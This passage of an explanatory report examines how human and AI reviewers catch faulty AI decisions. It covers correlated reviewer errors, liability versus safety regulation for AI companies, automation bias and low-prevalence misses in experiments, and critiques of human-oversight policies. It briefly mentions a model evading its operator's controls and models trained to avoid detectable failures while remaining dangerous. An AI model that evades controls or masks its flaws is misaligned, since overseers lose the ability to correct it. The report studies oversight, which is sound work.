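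With more than two reviewers, an organisation can reduce both kinds of error at once. For example, it can use two pairs of reviewers and pass an output if both members of either pair approve it. With the error rates above, the reviewers would pass 7.8% of faulty outputs and reject just under 1% of sound ones. Both rates are lower than a single reviewer's. Sah and Stiglitz show that repeating this construction brings both error rates as close to zero as one likes, and they conclude, "It is the cost of decision making that prevents perfect decision making." Repetition has this effect only if the reviewers' errors are independent.

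### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Let m be each reviewer's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same output, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same ones. Both reviewers miss a faulty output with probability

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss. The second is the covariance of the two misses, since a yes-or-no event with probability m has a variance of m(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. Requiring both approvals leaves 240 misses a year, three times the 80 an insurer would expect if it assumed independence.

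The second reviewer lowers the miss rate by m(1 − m)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit and a correlation of 1 eliminates it. Correlation also brings the either-may-approve arrangement closer to a single reviewer. At a correlation of 0.5, its misses fall from 36% to 28%, but its false alarms rise from 0.25% to 2.6% if they are equally correlated.

Correlation does not always change which arrangement is better. If it is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms, the reviewers disagree on half as many faulty files and half as many sound ones as independent reviewers would, and the break-even ratio stays at 14.5. If only the misses are correlated, the ratio doubles to 29. This could happen if two models lacked the same medical knowledge but raised false alarms for unrelated reasons. The insurer would then pay for both reviewers' false alarms but get much less protection than usual.

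Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend the Sah–Stiglitz model to larger groups with correlated errors. They measure correlation, ρ, between the scores that underlie the reviewers' answers, so their figures are not directly comparable with r. If each reviewer is right with probability p, which is above one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

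Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

as the group grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.5, this is about 12%. Even an unlimited number of such reviewers would get about one decision in eight wrong, so adding layers doesn't lead to perfect screening when reviewers share a source of error.

Li and Hai also tested the model on votes by 28 language models, whose errors were substantially correlated. On their scale, a simple majority rule had an expected loss of 60.25. Setting the number of required approvals by the relative harm of each kind of error reduced the loss to 52.50, even when the rule assumed that errors were independent. Also allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77, so more than four-fifths of the improvement came from weighing the harms. An insurer that can't yet measure how its reviewers' errors overlap can get much of the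 benefit by working out how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it should not trust a forecast of its miss rate that assumes independence.

The Sah–Stiglitz model leaves out incentives, as Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge. It assumes that reviewers' error rates don't depend on how many colleagues check the same file. A handler who knows that someone else will look may read less carefully, and 4% would then be too optimistic even if reviewers' errors were uncorrelated. The 1988 paper shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a reviewer can't improve the group's result by voting against their own judgment, but this result doesn't cover how carefully reviewers read.

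The basic model also takes the base rate as given. Sah and Stiglitz mention that people who propose projects will respond to what reviewers accept, and the same should be true of companies that build AI systems. If faulty outputs cost a company nothing, it has little reason to produce fewer of them.

### Liability against a safety standard

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers companies that can spend money to make accidents less likely. The model uses five quantities:

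- x is what a company spends on care.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar.
- h is the harm that an accident would do. It differs between companies, and each company knows its own.
- y is the company's assets, the most it can pay.
- q is the probability that someone sues after an accident.

Society would want each company to minimise x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the company instead minimises

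x + p(x)·q·min(h, y).

A company expects an accident to cost it q times the smaller of h and y, where q is the chance of a suit, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. It pays only if someone sues, and it can't pay more than it has. A company that could do $100,000 of harm, has assets of $60,000 and faces a 50% chance of a suit will take as much care as if it were certain to pay for $30,000 of harm.

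A regulator can require care directly, whether or not the company could pay for the harm it causes or anyone would sue. But the regulator in this model knows only how harm varies across companies, not how much harm any particular company would do. It must therefore set one standard for all of them, and it does best by choosing the standard s that minimises s + p(s)·E(h), where E(h) is the average harm. This standard is right for an average company, but it makes less dangerous companies spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

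Shavell proves that the standard is better than liability if lawsuits are rare enough, if companies' assets are low enough, or if companies are similar enough that one rule fits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability is better. If every company that causes harm is certain to be sued and can pay in full, liability alone leads each company to take the right level of care, and adding a standard brings no further benefit.

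Between these extremes, it is best to use both, with a lower standard than the regulator would choose alone. The standard makes the less dangerous companies take more care, since they would otherwise do too little because liability is diluted. The more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires because they have more to lose in court, so the regulator can relax it without much loss of safety. If liability is very weak, the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability, and no company will exceed it.

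### Shavell's example in numbers

Shavell illustrates this with companies whose accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, in steps of $1,000, with an equal number of companies at each step. The figures correspond to an accident probability of p(x) = e^(−x/10), where x is the dollars a company spends on care. A company whose accident would do h dollars of harm should then spend 10·ln(h/10), which ranges from $69 for the least dangerous companies to $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard on its own is 10·ln(5,500) = $86.12.

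Shavell considers three combinations of assets and suit probability and reports which regime wins in each. The formula also gives the expected cost per company, in care and harm together:

| Assets and chance of suit | Most care that liability induces | Cost under liability alone | Cost under the standard alone | Best standard with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $88.82 | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70 |
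| $70,000 and 65% | $84.23 | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $80.06 | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

In the first case, liability works nearly as well as perfect information, which would result in a cost of $94.62. A joint standard of $70 affects only companies whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the middle case, Shavell reports that liability beats the standard, but under the formula the standard costs four cents less. The joint standard in this case is $76, and it affects companies with potential harm below about $31,000.

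Liability adds nothing in the last case. No company expects to pay more than half of $60,000, and this threat alone would make even the most dangerous company spend only $80.06, well below the $86.12 standard. If the regulator relaxed the standard, the extra accidents would cost more than the safer companies would save. In the middle case, liability doesn't push anyone above $86.12 either, but the dangerous companies would still spend $84.23 under a relaxed standard, and the safer companies' savings would make up for the extra accidents.

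The example also shows that joint use may gain little. Adding the $70 standard in the first case lowers the expected cost per company by about a tenth of a cent. In the middle case, using both regimes saves about eight cents compared with the standard alone. These amounts depend on an invented accident curve, in which a little care prevents a great many accidents, so they can't be used to estimate the gain in practice. But Shavell's proof that joint use is best omits the cost of running two regimes, and in this example almost any such cost would exceed the gain.

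### Companies that can't pay

Limited assets can do more than lead an injurer to take too little care. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such an injurer may also take up an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits, since other people bear most of the risk. The injurer also has little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. The small firm that sold the insurer its claims software could be in this position.

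Compulsory insurance would make the firm count the full harm when it decides whether to sell the product. Whether it would also make the firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can check which tests the firm ran and charge less for good testing. Otherwise, moral hazard leaves the firm with even less reason to test.

Courts could try to correct for rare suits by awarding damages greater than the harm. If victims sue half the time, doubling the damages makes the expected payment equal to the harm, as Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains. In the third case above, this would fully restore the incentive for companies whose accidents do up to $30,000 of harm. It would change nothing for companies whose accidents could do $60,000 or more, because damages equal to the harm would already take everything they own.

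A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less than due care, works somewhat better when a company's assets are limited, because taking due care frees it from liability altogether. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) uses this to explain why a fairly undemanding regulatory standard can have a large effect. Take the most dangerous company in Shavell's third case, and suppose courts expect it to spend the ideal $92.10 on care. Its cheapest choice is to be negligent, spending $80.06 on care and expecting to pay $10 in damages, for a total of $90.06. If a regulator requires it to spend at least $88, negligence costs at least $92.52, so the company prefers to spend $92.10 and avoid liability. Any minimum between about $87.21 and $92.10 would have the same effect, so the regulator doesn't need to know the ideal amount exactly.

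### Administrative costs and mistakes in court

Shavell's 1983 paper names administrative cost as its main omission and suggests that including it would favour liability. A regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts act only after harm. In the third case, where the standard is cheaper by $3.31 per company, inspections costing more than about $3.40 each would make liability cheaper.

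In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Shavell illustrates this point with restaurants that should install sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4% to 1%. Verifying that a restaurant has one costs $500, and under regulation this has to be spent on every restaurant. Under negligence, restaurants install sprinklers to avoid liability, and a court has to verify this only for the 1% of restaurants that still have a fire, at an expected cost of $5 per restaurant. The comparison assumes that an investigation costs the same before and after a fire and that courts and regulators never make mistakes, and it leaves out what the parties spend on lawyers. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive.

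The 1983 model also omits mistakes by courts. If courts sometimes find careful companies negligent, some companies will protect themselves by taking too much care. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) studies how such mistakes may also keep safe companies out of the market. In its model, extra precautions do nothing for safe companies, but unsafe companies should take them. A court can see whether a company took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether the company is safe.

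Suppose precautions cost $1 million, an unsafe AI system without them has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and courts recognise an unsafe system 80% of the time. Damages must then be at least $12.5 million to make precautions worthwhile, since 10% of 80% of $12.5 million is $1 million. Suppose also that a safe system has a 5% chance of an accident, and that courts wrongly judge 20% of safe systems to be unsafe. The maker of a safe system would then pay an average of $125,000 in damages. If the maker would earn less than that from the system, it won't offer it, even if the system would do society far more than $125,000 of good.

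Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator classify companies in advance and that courts reduce damages for those it classifies as safe. The regulator can make mistakes too, but it must separate safe companies from unsafe ones well enough. Compliance should remove liability completely if even an unsafe company without precautions does more good than harm. Otherwise, it should only reduce the damages. They suggest that their theory might justify full protection for vaccines but not for aircraft.

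Shavell's 2012 paper concludes that compliance should not protect a company from negligence claims, because it is impractical for regulators to examine as many aspects of its behaviour as a court can. The disagreement depends partly on whether companies gain less from an activity than society does. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that without such a gap, strict liability gives the right result even if courts can't tell safe companies from unsafe ones. They also assume that government can't subsidise the activity and that companies can pay whatever a court awards. An AI company that asks for immunity in return for passing an audit should therefore have to show that society gains much more from its product than the company does, and that the audit can distinguish safe products from unsafe ones. A company that profits by taking customers from a competitor may gain more than society does, in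 which case this theory doesn't justify protecting it.

### Developers and deployers

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each regime costs to run. For AI, these factors favor different choices for companies that develop models and companies that deploy them.

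The insurer in the running example is a deployer, and it knows its policies, its patients and what its system does with them far better than a regulator could. Deployers also vary so much that a single standard for all of them would fit few. The insurer can pay for its errors, and inspecting every company that uses AI would be expensive. Three of the determinants therefore favour liability, but the chance of a suit does not. If only one wrongly refused patient in 20 sues, the insurer treats a $10,000 harm as if it were $500. How willing victims are to sue is an empirical question, but on Shavell's reasoning a low rate is enough to justify a standard for health claims in particular, where companies resemble each other more than deployers in general do.

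A developer of a very capable model knows how it trained and tested that model, which also favours liability. But a public body that receives accident reports from many developers may know something about their shared risks that no developer does. Shavell extends the 1983 model to cover this. In that example, companies expect a shared risk to add $10,000 to the harm, and only the regulator knows the true amount. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard to combine with liability is $81 if the true amount is $20,000 and $70 if it is $10,000. If the true amount is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because companies already take more than enough care.

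Suing a developer may be difficult because the harm passes through a deployer. The knee patient's lawyer might have to show that the refusal came from a flaw in the model rather than from the insurer's instructions or policy wording. But few companies develop the most capable models, so inspecting them costs little compared with the harm they might do. Some of that harm could also exceed any company's assets. The worst risks from advanced AI would belong with Shavell's own examples of risks that call for regulation, such as nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos, where the losses can be enormous or the cause hard to trace.

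### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to cover these risks as well. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't do this, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that would be impossible to compensate. In an essay for *Noema*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would pay no more if the disaster were even worse. In Shavell's model, the company pays min(h, y), and here h is far larger than y.

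Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. If an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for, and the accident shows that the system could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Companies would then expect to pay damages "roughly equal to the amount of harm they expect to cause", according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*.

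For example, suppose running a model for a year carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected harm each year, far more than the $100,000 from the smaller accident. If the court added $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay the missing $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion).

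This requires a court to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, the award would be $10 billion. The company would also have to be able to pay $1 billion, or the judgment-proof problem would return at a smaller scale. To address this second difficulty, Weil's framework also includes strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk. Shavell's analysis of insurance suggests that insurers would then need to observe how carefully developers work.

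The main objection is that companies would try to prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages and neglect the catastrophe. They might train a model to avoid the kinds of failure that lead to lawsuits without fixing whatever makes it dangerous. Society would then lose the warnings those accidents provide, while most of the catastrophic risk would remain. Weil agrees that this could happen, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The formula would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks rise and fall together.

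That is the right condition, but it means the court must estimate another quantity that is hard to measure. The link may be fairly clear for some accidents, such as when a model evades its operator's controls and does modest damage. For a wrongly refused knee operation there is hardly any link, and Weil's formula would add little or nothing. The companies will usually know more than the court about which fixes address the underlying problem, and they will have a strong interest in the answer.

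Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, seeing it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil answers them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of the most advanced AI, but concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that it has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award punitive damages, so any incentive for care has to come from requirements that apply before release.

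## Experiments on human reviewers

The earlier examples assumed that the insurer's handlers catch 80% or 95% of faulty decisions, because those figures made the arithmetic easy. Psychologists have found that people often catch less in comparable tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a mammogram. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and they do badly when a machine has already given them a wrong answer.

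### Rare faults

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people without special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which gives 2% instead of 1%, reports that false alarms fell as misses rose.

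The same thing happens to radiologists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 specialists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers stayed at about 1% of the cases the specialists read. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where they missed 12% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed at work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

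In signal detection theory terms, the radiologists' criterion c was about 0.2 at work and −0.3 in the laboratory, so they were more reluctant to call anything cancer when cancer was rare. Their sensitivity, d′, was also lower at work (1.4 against 1.8), but 100 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference. The settings differed in other ways too, since the radiologists' decisions in the laboratory didn't affect patients. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the radiologists more careful at work, not less.

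Some of this reluctance is sensible when faults are rare. But a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan, and people seem to respond more to how often a target appears than to how much it matters. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested this by offering higher rewards for rare targets. The rewards helped, but the frequency of the targets had a stronger effect.

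Some kinds of fault can also be much rarer than the overall base rate suggests. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. About 2% of the insurer's decisions are faulty, but misreadings of the clause on joint surgery might occur in only one decision in several thousand.

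Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. Such responses can hardly explain the misses by the radiologists, who filed a report on each case in the usual way. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mostly to lapses of attention, which a chance to correct responses would not fix.

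### Attempts to reduce the misses

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing searchers to wait before answering, filming them, splitting the display in two, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not yet looked at. The result on delay suggests that giving reviewers extra minutes per file may not solve the problem, although it may not carry over to claims files, which take time to read in a way that pictures don't.

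Some experiments found that having two people search reduced the effect, and others found that it did not. Two people who both expect to find nothing may well miss the same cases, so their errors would not be independent.

Planting known faults works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a target, the letter T, among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of the displays. In one version, they raised this share to 25% by mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Airports already plant images of weapons in X-rays of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

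The insurer would have to plant about 30,700 faulty files to raise their share from 2% to 25%, which would cost about $61,000 a year at $2 per review. The insurer could afford this, but handlers would get better mainly at finding the kinds of error it already knows about. Planting files could also lead to more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group used bursts of common targets with feedback, which raised both detections and false alarms.

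Motivation has smaller and less consistent effects. Kunar and colleagues had untrained people look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. People who were falsely told that they were missing about twice as many cancers as average then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. False feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms and didn't change how many cancers people missed. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers. Telling people how medically important the task was reduced the number of cancers they missed.

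### When a machine has already answered

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

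| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 mammograms | AI error rate above which readers improve on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The suggestions alone were right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%, so readers with little or moderate experience would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Very experienced readers were only slightly more accurate than the suggestions. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would make its results worse.

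Automation bias is only part of the reason. Readers at every level of experience also chose the wrong category for about one mammogram in five when they were shown the right one. A handler with the same error rate would reverse about a fifth of the insurer's sound decisions.

The experiment had no group of radiologists reading without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out, so we can't tell from it how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. For example, the wrong suggestions could have been on harder cases.

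*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammography experiment, though with only nine readers this difference may be chance.

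False reassurance from a machine may be more dangerous than a false warning, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms with cancer. The share of cancers the median reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If a screening model passes the knee refusal and a handler still has to sign it, the handler may barely read the file.

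Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied a different kind of advice in experiments on pretrial risk, where people used an algorithm's score to help judge the danger that criminal defendants posed. Green (2022) summarises these and other findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it. A person with an algorithm may therefore do better than a person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. People also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. Seeing a risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

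Explanations, the remedy that policymakers most often propose, did not help people use predictions better in the studies Green cites, and some made people trust wrong advice more. Showing people how a model worked made it harder for them to notice its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Even a plain warning may not be enough, since clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review.

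A more promising approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green cites two experiments in which such steps improved results. The insurer could hide the AI's decision until the handler has made one, but the handler would then have to decide every claim from scratch, which would take away much of the time that AI saves. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment didn't test this.

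### Overseeing discriminatory advice

The largest of these experiments tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

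The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference. The generic system led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That describes most of the individual choices well. But a small shift in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to turn the group's overall choices against women, and a reviewer who looks at one pair of applicants at a time is unlikely to notice it. Someone who examines all the choices together can see it easily, which is an argument for audits.

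The experiment can't provide a miss rate, because no single choice between two applicants was clearly an error. Participants also had a financial incentive to go along with discrimination, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they were given. Real employers may create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

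People deferred far more in an American hiring experiment, following biased recommendations 90% of the time (Norton, 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). One likely reason is the experiment's design. Participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom had equal credentials (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*), so nothing in the files gave them a reason to disagree with the machine. The European professionals chose between people who differed in age, income, education and interview score, and had opinions about all of these. Reviewers may therefore be weakest in close cases, where a biased system can most affect the outcome.

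### Checking what a language model writes

A claims system built on a language model can give the handler fluent reasons for its answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, summarise experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and explanations did not reliably help. They worry that, over months of use, each good answer makes people rely on the system a little more, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct this. They also point out that a model can cite real documents that don't support its conclusion. For example, a refusal of the knee operation might quote a real clause of the policy that doesn't apply to knee operations.

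Fluent text may worsen automation bias more than a bare score would, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment that gave trainee doctors in breast imaging wrong risk estimates from a language model. The paper counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have given the same wrong answer unaided, so measuring the AI's effect requires a comparison with unaided answers.

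Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing reviewers the exact passages a model relied on and asking them to justify important decisions in their own words. Both measures seem sensible for claims, where a handler can compare the passage with the policy. But explanations have performed poorly, so the insurer should test both measures before relying on them.

### From the laboratory to the office

Participants in most of these experiments were students or other volunteers with at most an hour's practice and nothing to lose from a mistake, so the results may understate how well reviewers perform. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention may not decline over time when professionals read real mammograms, although this decline is well documented in laboratories. Their own finding about medical importance also suggests that people perform better when more is at stake.

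Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would at work. The students who searched for letters had a target in one display out of ten, five times the insurer's base rate. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment worked with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. A handler whose system is wrong 2% of the time has more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its errors. Many laboratory participants also got feedback, while handlers rarely learn what they missed.

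These biases may not cancel out. The experiment by Evans and colleagues is the most useful guide because it measured professionals during their ordinary work, and they still missed 30%. But it didn't include wrong advice from a machine, and reading a mammogram is very different from reading an insurance policy.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green's article is the best-known attempt to draw policy conclusions from this research. It surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful".

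Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can escape a rule about solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion doesn't help if people override algorithms in the wrong cases. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the evidence for themselves. Many officials are already free to disagree, and the experiments on explanations and automation bias cast doubt on whether reviewers can do the other two.

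The second part of the argument is that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about systems that agencies should not be using and by shifting blame to the people with the least control. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

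Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning of Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a decision.

Green would require an agency to publish a report before using an algorithm for an important decision, showing that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system was in use. The public or an elected body, such as a city council, would have to approve the report.

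### Does the conclusion follow?

A reviewer who often fails may still be better than none, but not if every stop reverses the decision and the reviewer stops too many sound ones. Suppose the insurer's handlers were as accurate as the radiologists at work, missing 30% of faulty decisions and stopping 20% of sound ones. They would catch 1,400 errors a year and stop 19,600 sound decisions. If each stop reversed the decision, wrong outcomes would rise from 2,000 to 20,200, and the insurer should not use the handlers as reviewers. With the same miss rate, they would reduce wrong outcomes only if they stopped fewer than 1.4% of sound decisions.

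If each stop instead leads to a second look that always finds the right answer, only 600 errors remain. At the earlier prices of $2 for a review and $20 for a second look, this would cost $620,000 a year, or about $443 for each error corrected. That is worth paying if the average error does $5,000 of harm, but not if it does $300. Green's evidence that people override algorithms badly is therefore a much stronger argument against giving reviewers the last word than against letting them ask for a second look.

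There is also evidence that reviewers can help. The 2026 review of imaging reports describes a pathology tool that improved readers' overall results even though it misled them on hard cases. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that human review is unreliable, but not that it adds nothing.

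Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is persuasive for predictions of the risk that a defendant will commit a crime, because nobody can check them at the time. It is less persuasive for a refused claim, because a handler who knows which clause the system relied on can look it up, and that may be quicker than deciding the claim afresh.

Even useful reviewers could leave customers worse off by giving false reassurance. If a reviewer misses 30% of a system's errors, and the second look at each flagged case is always right, 30% of the errors remain. If having that reviewer persuades the insurer to buy a system that makes more than 3.3 times as many errors as a better one, customers are worse off than they would be with the better system and no reviewer. Green gives examples of this kind of reassurance but doesn't estimate how often it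 changes what agencies adopt, so the harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

The proposal has its own weakness, because it does not treat people and machines alike. When an algorithm is untrustworthy, or a decision calls for a lot of discretion, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps. The existing officials don't have to pass a similar test, although Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms predict more accurately than public servants. By Demsetz's standard, an agency should have to measure the performance of both the officials and the algorithm. For decisions that follow fixed rules, Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Many insurance claims probably belong in that group.

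Requiring evidence that oversight works is still the most useful part of the proposal, and it need not be expensive. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to check their readers. If the insurer planted 200 faulty files among its 100,000, handlers would hardly notice the change in the rate of faulty files. If handlers missed 30% of faulty files, the estimated miss rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true one. The insurer could measure false alarms in the same way by planting sound files.

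## Controlled trials of AI-assisted review

An insurer that wants to check its AI system can use one handler, two handlers, a second AI model, or a handler and a model together. The best evidence on how these options compare comes from breast screening. Many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI can be compared with an established standard, and many of the cancers that readers miss are found within two years.

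### A randomised trial in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas only on those that scored 8 or more. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader. At that rate, 100 examinations take about 110 readings instead of 200, which is consistent with the 44% fall in workload that the trial measured.

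| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
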